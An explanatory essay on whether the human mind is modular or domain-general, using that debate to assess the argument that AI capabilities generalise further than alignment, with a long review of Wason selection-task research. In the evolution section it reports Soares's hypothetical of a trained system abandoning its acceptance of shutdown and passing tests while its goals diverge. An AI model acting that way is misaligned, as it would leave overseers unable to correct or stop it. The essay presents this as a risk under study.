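# Domain-general and modular accounts of human intelligence, and what they show about how far abilities and dispositions carry over

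## Why would the human mind be evidence about trained AI systems?

Some cognitive scientists hold that the human mind consists of many mechanisms, each specialised for one kind of problem, such as recognising faces or choosing safe food. Others think it also has a general-purpose core that people can apply to almost anything. The dispute belongs to psychology, neuroscience and anthropology, but some AI researchers follow it because they see a likeness between the way companies train AI systems and the blind trial and error by which natural selection produced the human mind.

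Natural selection shaped human brains while people lived by hunting and gathering, as they did for most of the history of the species. A talent for calculus did not help anyone raise more children then, yet people with much the same brains went on to invent calculus and land on the Moon. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface. People have flown faster and dived deeper in vehicles they designed, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

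Human motives did not change at the same pace. Natural selection favours heritable traits that lead their bearers to pass on more copies of their genes. Biologists measure this success as inclusive genetic fitness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* defines as an individual's own offspring plus the offspring of relatives, weighted by closeness of kinship. Helping a relative can therefore evolve when rb > c, where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper and r is their degree of relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so a trait that leaves its bearer with one fewer child can still spread if it gives a sister three more.

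Hardly anybody plans a life around maximising genetic fitness. If people did, Steven Byrnes remarks in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), they would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) describes two offers that a true fitness maximiser would accept at once. The first would replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a calculating mechanism that does the same useful work, such as leading the person to safe places with plenty of food, but with more foresight. The second would kill the person now and use the same atoms to build a replacement that spreads the person's genes as efficiently as those atoms allow. Soares expects readers to refuse both. Soares grants that people love their children, but argues that they would go on loving a child who somehow gave up its genome. Behavioural ecologists often model animals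 as if they maximised fitness, and these models can be useful without describing what any animal wants.

### Capabilities and dispositions

Research on AI has its own terms for the difference between what people can do and what they want. A capability is what a system can do when it tries, and a disposition is what it tends to choose or pursue. In people, dispositions are motives and values. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, where they call dispositions "propensities" and list 28 of them, including risk aversion, altruism and the need for power.

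An AI system's dispositions can lead it to perform worse than its abilities allow. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce worse ones because it favours workers of a certain age or gender.

They also express the difference mathematically. For a capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, so a higher θ always makes success more likely, and the probability is one half when θ equals b. For a disposition, success requires a level between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability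 is proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), which rises and then falls as θ increases.

Suppose a system can choose a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, and a moderate one takes the best option, the 50% chance of $30. If no amount of a trait can be too much, u goes to infinity, the factor containing it becomes 1, and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. In this model, more of a capability helps on every task that draws on it, while the best level of a disposition varies from task to task.

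### The argument from evolution

In 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares each drew a forecast about AI from the human case, Yudkowsky in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* and Soares in *A central AI alignment problem*. Both put it as the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, where alignment means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. Natural selection shaped human abilities and human motives together, by the single standard of inclusive genetic fitness.
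2. Human abilities later extended to domains that had played no part in that selection.
3. Human motives did not come to track inclusive genetic fitness, even after people became able to understand it.
4. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the respect that matters.
5. Therefore the abilities of trained systems will extend further beyond their training than their dispositions will.

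For premise 2, Soares notes that humanity reached the Moon without first spending generations weeding out bad rocket engineers. Premise 3, about motives, depends on the order of events. Apes ate from hunger and mated for pleasure, since they could not have reasoned about gene counts. Their human descendants can, but they kept the old drives and invented condoms. Yudkowsky adds that the break between those drives and reproduction came late. It was caused by contraception rather than farming, as part of a burst of technology that was very fast by the standards of natural selection.

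Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to their book, why selection would produce drives toward substitutes for what it selects for. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any squirrel could have understood what a winter is, so an urge to hide nuts spread. In human ancestors, genes that tied pleasure to the taste of sugar were much easier for selection to find than genes that tied it to a concept of nutrition. Sweetness was a sign of nourishment in the ancestral environment, but it stopped being a reliable sign once people could manufacture sweets.

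Understanding Premise 4 requires some knowledge of how AI systems are trained. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce those errors. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network learns from a very large, broad body of data, for instance by predicting the next word in billions of pages of text. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, targeted set of data, often to change how the system behaves.

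Gradient descent only partly resembles natural selection, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves stress in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Both processes blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour meets some requirement. But natural selection could pass on only what fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly.

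One example would be weak evidence for a forecast on its own, but both authors also give a reason to expect the same outcome again. Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back" at a wrong belief. A system with a false picture of the world makes bad predictions, training penalises them, and the correction fits easily with everything else the system has learned to predict. But training does not penalise a goal that agrees with the training signal in every case the training covers and departs from it elsewhere.

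Soares describes good reasoning as an "attractor well", meaning that systems tend to develop it from many starting points, because they learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks. Those lessons don't determine what a system uses its reasoning for, and no comparably strong pull draws it towards the goals its developers prefer. Improving its reasoning may even undo earlier training. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to abandon a habit of accepting shutdown.

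To show how this could mislead developers, Soares imagines a company called OpenMind. It trains its systems in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly, and every test goes well. Then one system becomes able to master fields far from anything in its training. Soares predicts that its trained resistance to wishful thinking will carry over to those fields but its acceptance of shutdown will not. Answering moral questions correctly is a capability, so it doesn't ensure that the system wants to act on the answers, just as learning about inclusive genetic fitness doesn't make people want it.

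Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge dispute the forecast. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) traces the human leap to the point when people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors, and Millidge thinks alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. Byrnes largely shares the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares, but thinks learning within one lifetime resembles AI training more closely than evolution does.

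### Specialised and general mechanisms

A mechanism is domain-specific if it works on only one kind of content, and domain-general if it works on many. A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of problem, though authors differ on what else makes something a module. The instincts by which bees build hives and beavers build dams are domain-specific. *General intelligence*, an article on LessWrong, gives the example of a person who can look at a hive and a dam and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. The article uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets people learn so many domains for which they have no instinct, and deliberately leaves open how that capacity works.

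Generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. The methods behind AlphaGo, a later Go-playing program, also worked well for chess and Atari video games. People are far more general than either program, but not completely general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are truly general and urge AI developers to pursue specialisation.

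The organisation of the mind matters at several points in the argument from evolution. Premise 2, read only as a record of human achievements, holds on any theory of the mind. Extending the argument to AI also requires that training would produce whatever caused human abilities to spread. Yudkowsky proposes that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions. The supplement on general intelligence illustrates the difference between general and special-purpose abilities with an example. Alice, who is new in town, memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive somewhere new, avoid the rush hour or even lay out the streets of another town.

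The thesis of massive modularity holds that the mind, including reasoning and decision making, consists largely or wholly of modules. If this is right, something other than a single general mechanism must explain how human abilities spread to new areas. *General Evolvable Brains*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises the possibility that humans have an extra-large toolbox of modules that can connect in many ways. Combining such modules could have been enough to get people to the Moon. Whether a trained network would go as far beyond its training would depend on which tools it had acquired and how freely they could combine.

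Premises 1 and 3 rely on abilities and motives being separate, so that one can carry over to new situations without the other. This is plausible if one general faculty of reasoning serves many narrow drives, such as hunger and the fear of heights. It is less plausible if each module has its own aim. If the mechanism by which people spot cheats also produces the urge to punish them, for example, that ability and motive would carry over together or not at all, and the human case would offer less of an asymmetry to project onto AI. The same question arises for AI under premise 4, because two very similar procedures can still produce differently organised systems.

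### What "generalises" can mean

People who say that an ability generalises may mean any of three things, which need not occur together. Reach is the use of existing mental machinery on problems that did not shape it, as when people use a primate brain to design aircraft. Practice transfer is improvement on one task caused by practising another. Psychologists call it near transfer if the tasks are alike, as when someone who learned to drive in a red car drives a blue one, and far transfer if they differ, as they would if chess lessons raised a child's marks in mathematics. Shared machinery means that different tasks use the same brain regions, or the same units of a network. For example, some regions of the frontal and parietal lobes become active both when a person does difficult sums and when the person tries to remember a set of locations.

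Practice at one skill may not improve another, even when both use the same machinery. Typists and pianists use the same fingers, and many of the same brain areas to move them, but years of typing do not teach someone to play a sonata.

A whole species can also have broad reach without much practice transfer. In a hypothetical group of a thousand people, anyone can learn any of a thousand crafts, from casting bronze to long division, but skill in one craft never makes another easier, so practice transfer is zero. Each person learns a different craft, improves it a little and teaches it to one successor, who does the same. After fifty generations, the group has a thousand crafts, each improved fifty times, and can combine them in projects far beyond any one member's abilities.

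Science works partly this way. Byrnes describes it as a loop in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up and build new ones on them. Much of this building is spread across many people. When a healthy scientific community finds that an idea is wrong, it drops the idea from its textbooks, and the next generation learns the corrected version. The Moon landing drew on thousands of specialists, and designing the engines did not have to make the engineers better at navigation.

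The imagined thousand do share one broad ability, learning an unfamiliar craft from a teacher. Their achievements alone wouldn't show whether that ability comes from one general mechanism or from many modules working together.

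## Is the mind made of specialised mechanisms?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor divided the mind into two kinds of system. Modules turn what reaches the eyes and ears into a description of the world, and general-purpose "central" systems use that description to decide what to believe and do. Within about a decade, some evolutionary psychologists were arguing that modules do the reasoning as well.

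### Fodor's modules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), an entry last revised in July 2025, lists nine features that Fodor associated with modules:

- domain specificity: one module may handle only faces, another only spoken sentences
- mandatory operation: the right input sets it going whether the person likes it or not, so English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise
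- limited access from outside: people are aware of its result but not of the steps that led there
- speed: it takes half a second or less
- informational encapsulation: while working, it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind
- shallow outputs: it may identify a dog or a chair, but not a proton
- fixed neural architecture: it has its own circuits in the brain
- characteristic breakdown: an injury can remove it and leave other abilities intact, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces
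- characteristic development: it appears on a regular schedule, as when children everywhere say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24

Fodor did not require a system to have all nine features, and thought it could be more or less modular. He considered encapsulation the most important feature. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads point inwards on one and outwards on the other. Measuring the lines changes what people believe but not what they see, because the visual system cannot use the new belief. Encapsulation also helps to explain other features. A system that uses little information can finish quickly and with little processing, and one that is unaffected by a person's goals will run whether or not the person wants it to. Fodor thought encapsulation aided survival too, since an animal that saw what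 it hoped or expected to see would not live long.

Psychologists still disagree about whether perception is encapsulated. In one experiment, a cough replaced the first sound of a word ending in "eel". Listeners heard "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and "peel" if it mentioned an orange, so their knowledge of what makes sense seems to have affected what they heard. Other effects of this kind have turned out to be weaker evidence against encapsulation. People who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one, but the difference vanished when experimenters asked people to report only how far away the target looked. The ball's weight probably affected their judgement rather than their vision.

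Fodor argued that the systems that fix beliefs are not modular, because deciding what to believe requires access to everything a person knows, and an encapsulated system can use only part of it. Someone wondering why a friend is late may need to think about trains, the weather or the friend's marriage, and nobody can say in advance which kinds of knowledge will matter. Fodor took science as the model, remarking that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy". Scientists also prefer simple theories that disturb little of what they already accept, and they can judge that only by looking at their beliefs as a whole.

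Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection* (2004), objects that science is a public, social activity and a poor model for individual thought. This weakens Fodor's analogy but probably not his conclusion, because his argument requires only that everyday thinking draws on many kinds of knowledge, which is hard to deny.

### Massive modularity

Defenders of massive modularity accept Fodor's view that perception is modular and argue that the rest of the mind is too. The best-known are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (Samuels, 1998) sets out and disputes their case. Cosmides and Tooby compare the mind to "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", including systems for learning grammar, recognising faces, keeping track of one's position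 and detecting cheats. The anthropologist Dan Sperber goes further. His *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (2001) describes a mind that is "modular through and through", with some modules no bigger than a single concept, and he himself calls the thesis extremist.

These writers all use "module" somewhat differently from Fodor. Carruthers compares modules to the parts of a hi-fi system, in which the tape deck works without the CD player. Modules in this sense can share parts, and they need not be fast or fully encapsulated, as long as each consults only some of the information in the rest of the mind while it works. Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, explains how this could happen without any fixed barrier. A module might follow a quick search procedure and a rule for when to stop, so that it never consults most of what the person knows.

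This looser definition protects massive modularity from Fodor's argument, because a system that can draw on outside information may be able to do some things he thought modules could not. But the definition also makes modules harder to distinguish from a general reasoner that searches its memory sensibly.

### Specialists against a general-purpose tool

Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection would have favoured specialised mechanisms over general ones:

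1. When two problems need different solutions, two specialised solutions will work better than a single one that has to serve for both.
2. Human ancestors had to solve many different problems, such as finding food, choosing mates, avoiding predators and keeping clear of poisonous plants.
3. Natural selection tends to replace worse solutions with better ones.
4. So the human mind probably contains many specialised mechanisms.

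Carruthers supports this by comparing the mind to the body. We don't expect one organ to both pump blood and do the work of the liver, so he argues that we shouldn't expect one mental organ to estimate quantities, predict collisions and work out what other people are thinking.

Samuels replies that a specialised solution could be a specialised body of knowledge rather than a specialised mechanism. On what he calls the library model, people are born with bodies of knowledge about physical objects, other minds and so on, and one general-purpose processor uses all of them. Cosmides and Tooby's claim that "a jack of all trades is necessarily a master of none" is about a general mechanism that treats every problem alike. A processor that uses different knowledge for different problems does not have that weakness, and Samuels finds no argument that modules would outperform it.

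The two models are hard to tell apart by experiment. For example, psychologists test whether people understand others' beliefs by telling a story in which Sally puts a marble in one place and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look, a person has to understand that she now has a false belief. In the studies Samuels cites, autistic adolescents and adults with normal IQs often had trouble with such tests, which four-year-olds routinely pass. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, routinely passed even though their average IQs were in the 50s and 60s. Damage to either a module for understanding minds or a store of knowledge about minds would explain why the autistic participants struggled. People with Williams syndrome failed harder tests of the same ability, which is also consistent with both models.

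Specialised mechanisms also may not have evolved, even if they would have been a better design. Natural selection can act only on existing variants, and it can't always change one part without changing others. The number of human lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical. Brain areas also tend to change in size together. If selection could not adjust each mental ability separately, it might not have produced a separate mechanism for each.

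### Learning what counts as success

Cosmides and Tooby also claim that a purely general learner could never have survived in the ancestral environment. A creature can learn from its mistakes only if it can recognise them, and what counts as a mistake varies from domain to domain. It is a mistake to have sex with close relatives, to refuse them help that would be easy to give, or to approach a hungry lion. These mistakes all reduce genetic fitness, but nobody can observe that directly, and they have no visible feature in common. A woman who helps her sister cannot tell whether the help satisfied Hamilton's rule, rb > c, because the relevant pattern shows up only over many generations. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that evolution must have supplied the standards, and that each domain with its own standard of success must have a separate mechanism.

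The first half of that conclusion is persuasive, because a learner with no built-in standards would have nothing to learn from. But Samuels points out that "general-purpose" can describe either a mechanism that works on many kinds of problem or one that also starts with no specialised knowledge. The argument rules out only a mind made entirely of mechanisms of the second kind. A person whose general mechanism included innate knowledge that incest is a mistake would avoid it without any module for sexual behaviour. The argument may be stronger for motives than for reasoning, because knowing a standard doesn't make anyone want to meet it.

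### The problem of endless search

A third argument is that a general system would take too long to choose a plan. Suppose a forager has ten options at each step and needs a plan ten steps long. There are 10^10 (ten billion) such plans, and someone who could check a thousand a second would need almost four months. If knowledge about food and terrain rules out all but two options at each step, only 2^10 = 1,024 plans remain, and checking them takes about a second. Cosmides and Tooby infer that a general system, which has no such knowledge, could not have kept a forager alive. This argument can be answered with the library model too. The knowledge shortens the search, and a general processor could use it just as a module could.

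Carruthers has a version that the library model does not answer so easily, because in his version the trouble comes from having too much information:

1. The mind works by computation.
2. Its computations must be feasible for a creature with limited time and memory.
3. A computation is feasible only if the system that performs it is cut off from most of the information in the mind.
4. So the mind consists wholly or largely of modules.

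The force of the third premise shows in the task of checking whether a new belief is consistent with everything a person already believes. Comparing it with the old beliefs one at a time is not enough, since it may conflict with several of them together but with none of them alone. If there are n old beliefs, there are 2^n combinations to check, counting the empty one. Ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations, twenty give about a million and forty give about a trillion. People have far more than forty beliefs, but a module that could consult only ten of them would have to check at most 1,024 combinations.

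In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, Samuels replied that a system can have access to information without examining all of it. A reasoner with access to forty beliefs might compare a new one only with the 780 pairs of old ones, or might stop after the first thousand combinations. Both methods are feasible, and neither makes any belief permanently inaccessible. Feasible thinking therefore requires restricted search, but not modules. Even if every system in the mind lacked access to some information, that alone would not make each of them a module.

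This reply shows that the argument is not a proof, but anyone who believes in a general reasoner still faces a hard question. Checking only pairs will miss every conflict that involves three old beliefs, and stopping after a thousand combinations will miss any conflict that would have turned up later. Yet people often do think of the relevant fact, and a theory of general reasoning has to explain how they find it so quickly. Fodor thought that nobody had any idea, and was therefore pessimistic about the science of thought. Carruthers takes the problem as a reason to keep working on modular theories.

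### Getting information to the right module

Fodor thought massive modularity, the view that the mind is made entirely of specialised modules, was self-defeating. If a mind had one module for triangles and another for squares, some mechanism would have to route each shape to the right module, and that mechanism would have to handle both shapes. Adding more modules would only widen the range of inputs it had to handle. A mind made of specialised modules would therefore need at least one more general mechanism to route inputs to them.

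Clark Barrett compares mental modules to enzymes. Barrett and Kurzban explain in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) that many different enzymes can float in the same pool of molecules, and each binds only to molecules that fit its shape, with no central system to match them up. Modules could likewise share a pool of information, with each responding only to what meets its own input conditions. Eyes and ears work this way, since both are exposed to light and sound but each responds to only one of them.

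Barrett's model shows that a modular mind does not need a dispatcher, but it does not explain how such a mind would use the right module at the right time when several could respond. Sperber suggests that modules compete for limited processing resources. For example, someone who sees a wet street will normally infer that it has been raining. But if the city washes the street on the first of every month, and today is the first, that inference is a bad one. The date may make the memory of street washing more prominent, so that it wins the competition and blocks the inference about rain. No module has to search everything the person knows. Sperber admits that this line of research is too vague to win research funding, but it does show that Fodor had not considered every alternative.

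Thoughts that mix different kinds of content pose a related problem for modular accounts. A person can wonder whether a horse has beliefs, which combines the subject matter of two supposed modules. Carruthers thinks the language system, itself a module, joins their outputs.

### Proper and actual domains

A massively modular theory also has to explain how people cope with recent inventions such as aircraft, chess sets and tax forms. Sperber supplied the main explanation in *The modularity of thought and the epidemiology of representations* (1994) by distinguishing a module's proper domain, which is what it evolved to deal with, from its actual domain, which is whatever triggers it. Sperber explains in *Modularity and relevance* (2005) that a module can only use imperfect signs to pick out the things it evolved for, so anything else that shows the same signs will also trigger it.

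The proper domain of disgust, for example, presumably includes faeces and other sources of infection. When psychologists offered people fudge shaped like faeces, many were reluctant to eat it, although they knew it was fudge. The fudge belonged to the actual domain of disgust but not to its proper domain.

A mechanism can be useful for tasks it did not evolve to do, though the mismatch sometimes causes problems. Barrett and Kurzban suggest that driving may use systems that evolved to help people avoid collisions on foot, and that chess may use systems for outwitting rivals. They add that modules can deal with new problems by combining in new ways. The immune system does something similar when it fights germs that no human ancestor ever met. Each immune cell recognises only a particular molecular shape, but the body can assemble the recognising parts in so many combinations that some cell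 will probably fit a new germ.

The psychologists Chiappe and Gardner, quoted in Pietraszewski and Wertz's *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2021), object that a new problem will not always happen to fit an existing module and receive a suitable response. Sometimes people have to think hard and improvise.

Massive modularity and the library model predict different performance in new domains. If massive modularity is true, people should be good at a new task when it resembles an ancestral one in relevant ways or when a combination of modules can handle it. They should do badly when no module fits, and make systematic mistakes when the wrong module responds. If the library model is true, success should depend mainly on what people know about the subject, whether that knowledge is innate or learned. Both models therefore predict uneven performance. They differ most over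 problems that resemble nothing in the ancestral environment, where a general processor could still make a slow start but a mind with only narrow modules could not.

In Fodor's account, the mind's central systems can apply any piece of knowledge to any problem, so he would expect people to be able to reason about almost any subject they can form concepts for. He thought nobody understood how those systems work, so he offers little guidance on which subjects people will find hard.

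### Is the dispute real?

Pietraszewski and Wertz think that the two sides of this debate have misunderstood each other for decades. They distinguish three levels at which a mind can be described. The intentional level describes a person who sees, wants and decides, the functional level describes mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the implementational level describes cells and chemicals. Similarly, vanilla ice cream can be described by its taste, by the molecule responsible for the taste, or by the particles that make up the molecule, and it would be a mistake to complain that a drawing of the molecule leaves out the taste.

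Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor at the intentional level. When he calls a system encapsulated, he means that it is cut off from what the person knows, which requires a central "you" with access to everything else. At the functional level there is no such "you", only mechanisms, none of which has access to everything. Evolutionary psychologists work at this level and use "module" for any mechanism with its own function. Pietraszewski and Wertz say that massive modularity in this sense is "boringly axiomatic", because natural selection builds organisms out of functions, their by-products and random noise. They recommend giving up the word "module".

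In *Making sense of the modularity debate*, Egeland (2024) argues that a real disagreement remains, because many people on both sides use "module" to mean something domain-specific, and whether a mechanism is domain-specific is a question that can be asked at the functional level. Barrett and Kurzban themselves say that functionally specialised mechanisms are always domain-specific.

Egeland also denies that the theory of natural selection implies that the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms. The Price equation expresses the core of the theory. In simplified form it is Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is a trait such as height, w is fitness, a bar marks an average and Δ marks a change. The average of the trait rises when individuals with more of it tend to have higher fitness. Biologists can derive Hamilton's rule from the equation with a few more assumptions, but they cannot derive the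 claim about domain-specific mechanisms, so that claim needs evidence of its own.

Egeland has the stronger argument in this exchange, but confusion over the word "domain" has still done the debate some harm. Barrett and Kurzban define a domain by the form of the input, not its subject matter. They classify the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p, then q" as domain-specific because it accepts only if–then statements. Those statements can be about any subject, so the rule is domain-general under the ordinary definition, which goes by subject matter. Anyone who adopts Barrett and Kurzban's definition can accept massive modularity and still believe that some mechanisms reason about every subject, which is much of what opponents of massive modularity wanted to defend.

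According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on modularity (revised in 2025), compelling general arguments for massive modularity are "hard to come by", and studies of brain damage offer little evidence for modules in high-level thought. Villena draws a similar conclusion about the arguments, but would keep massive modularity as a way of generating hypotheses. Researchers who ask which problems our ancestors had to solve may discover real psychological traits, even if the mind as a whole is not massively modular.

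Egeland suggests testing the theories through their predictions about individual differences. If people rely on one general ability for many tasks, those who do well on one kind of mental test should tend to do well on others. If they rely on many independent modules, there is no obvious reason to expect this. Scores on different mental tests do correlate positively, which favours a general ability. But this evidence is not decisive, because if modules share parts, as Carruthers allows, their performance would also tend to correlate.

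## Does human reasoning depend on what it is about?

The best-known experimental evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Almost everyone fails some versions of the puzzle, but most people solve others that have the same logical form and a different subject. If people reasoned with one general set of logical rules, changing the subject should make little difference to how well they do.

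### The four-card task

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, G, 7 and 8. The task is to pick the cards that need turning over to check whether all four obey this rule: if a card has an A on one side, it has a 7 on the other.

The answer is the A and the 8. A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is false only when P occurs without Q, which here means an A paired with a number other than 7. The A might have the wrong number on its back, and the 8 might have an A. The G cannot break the rule, which covers only cards with an A. The 7 cannot break it either, because the rule does not require a 7 to have an A behind it, but choosing the 7 is a tempting mistake.

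Only five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (2021). Another 46% chose the equivalents of the A and the 7, and 33% chose only the A. In later experiments, usually about 10% of people have got it right.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers checking for under-age drinkers. Each of four cards showed either a person's drink (beer or Coke) or a person's age (16 or 22), and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The magazine Nautilus reports that 75% correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Beer is P and being under age is not-Q, so these are the same two cards that most people fail to choose when the rule is about letters and numbers.

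Psychologists call this a content effect. They first suspected that people reason better about familiar things, but Griggs and Cox could not reproduce some earlier successes with rules about travel and postage when they tested Americans, as Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts. Familiarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for good reasoning. People still do badly with everyday rules such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice", and Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that people do just as well with bizarre bargains they have never heard of, such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root", as with familiar ones.

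### Permissions and cheats

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people have a "permission schema", a set of four inferences for any rule that allows an action only if a condition is met. If someone takes the action, they must meet the condition; if they don't take it, they need not. If they meet the condition, they may take the action; if they don't meet it, they must not. The first and last inferences show that the beer drinker and the 16-year-old need checking, and the other two leave nothing to check. Cheng and Holyoak found that people did well even with an abstract permission rule that had no story about beer or police. Such a schema is narrower than logic but still covers etiquette, safety and office procedure as well as trade.

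Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that exchanging favours can evolve only if those who cooperate can recognise cheats and stop dealing with them. She therefore predicted that people have a mechanism specifically for reasoning about bargains of the form "if you take the benefit, you must meet the requirement". It should lead them to look for anyone who has taken the benefit without meeting the requirement, even when that is not the logically correct choice.

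In the cassava bargain, applying logic and looking for cheats lead to different choices. Getting a tattoo is P and receiving cassava is Q, so the logically correct choice is to check people with tattoos and people without cassava. Someone looking for cheats should instead check people who have cassava and people without tattoos, which are Q and not-P. When Cosmides reversed bargains in this way, people chose as if they were looking for cheats. This is good evidence that the subject matter does more than help people apply ordinary logic. It is weaker evidence against a permission schema, because people might restate the bargain to themselves as "if you eat cassava, you must have a tattoo" and then check it as a permission.

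Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug (1992) gave people the same rule but varied whose side they took. One rule was that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. People who took the employee's side mostly looked for someone who had worked the weekend and got no day off. People who took the employer's side mostly looked for someone who had taken the day off without working the weekend. A cheater-detection mechanism would produce this switch, because each party can cheat the other in only one way. A more general tendency to look for violations that harm one's own side would also produce it, and this is closer to the account that Ken Manktelow and David Over defended.

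### The patient R.M.

If one general mechanism handles all rules about what people may do, brain damage that impairs reasoning about bargains should also impair reasoning about safety rules, such as "if you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask". Both kinds of rule set conditions on an action, and healthy people find them equally easy. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, tested this prediction with R.M., a man whose bicycle accident at 25 had damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, and cut off much of the input to the amygdala on both sides of his brain. His IQ scores were in the normal range.

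R.M. solved 70% of the safety problems, about the same as the 71% average of people without brain damage. But he solved only 38.9% of the problems about bargains, compared with their average of 69.8%. His gap of 31 percentage points was far outside the usual range, since their average gap was 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 11.5. Two other patients with extensive damage in overlapping areas showed almost no gap. The bargain problems R.M. got wrong were not the ones healthy people found hardest. His family also reported that he did not notice when people took advantage of him.

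This is the most direct evidence that reasoning about exchange can fail separately, but it comes from one man. As Stone and colleagues acknowledge, the case would be much stronger with a patient who showed the opposite pattern, spotting cheats but not unsafe behaviour. R.M.'s difficulty may also have a less specific explanation, because he had trouble with other people's thoughts and feelings generally and scored below the comparison patients on recognising social blunders. Checking a bargain may require thinking about what the other party wants and intends, which checking for a safety mask does not. A brain-imaging experiment in *Theory of mind broad and narrow* (Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, 2006) fits this explanation, because regions involved in understanding other minds were active when people reasoned about exchange but not about precautions.

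### Changing two words

Cosmides and colleagues tried to separate cheater detection from the permission schema by changing rules as little as possible. In one experiment, students read about a tribe whose members had to tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle before doing something. In another, the story had them working for the department store Sears and checking its paperwork. A different group of 25 students read each version.

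| When the rule applied | What it required | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Going out at night | Red rock on ankle | 80% |
| Staying home at night | Red rock on ankle | 52% |
| Taking out the garbage | Red rock on ankle | 44% |
| A sale of more than $30 | Manager's signature | 72% |
| A blue inventory form | Manager's signature | 48% |
| A blue inventory form | Filing in a metal bin | 32% |

All six are permission rules, so people using the schema should do equally well on them. Only going out at night and making an expensive purchase are obvious benefits that someone might cheat to get, and people did best on those two versions. When another group read that taking out the garbage was dangerous and the rock gave protection, 72% answered correctly. Cosmides and colleagues attribute this to a second specialised mechanism, for avoiding hazards.

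The groups were small, and the gap between the going-out and staying-home versions was only 20 correct answers to 13. But the consistent decline is hard to reconcile with a schema that ignores benefits. The results are also hard to explain by cheater detection and hazard avoidance alone, because even the hardest of these versions was easier than the version with letters and numbers usually is. Rules about conduct therefore seem to help people somewhat even when there is nobody to catch and no danger to avoid.

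The last experiment kept the same rule throughout. Children could attend Grover High, a very good school, only if they lived in Grover City, and people had to check the work of four volunteers who assigned pupils to schools. The story varied whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they had children of their own who could benefit, and whether they could easily tell which file belonged to which child. When all three conditions held, 64% of people chose the right cards, compared with 46% when two held and 26% when one or none did. A general concern with losses does not explain the drop, since a child who gets into Grover High by accident costs taxpayers as much as one whose mother cheated. Cosmides and colleagues conclude that the mechanism detects people who are disposed to cheat and responds little to accidental violations.

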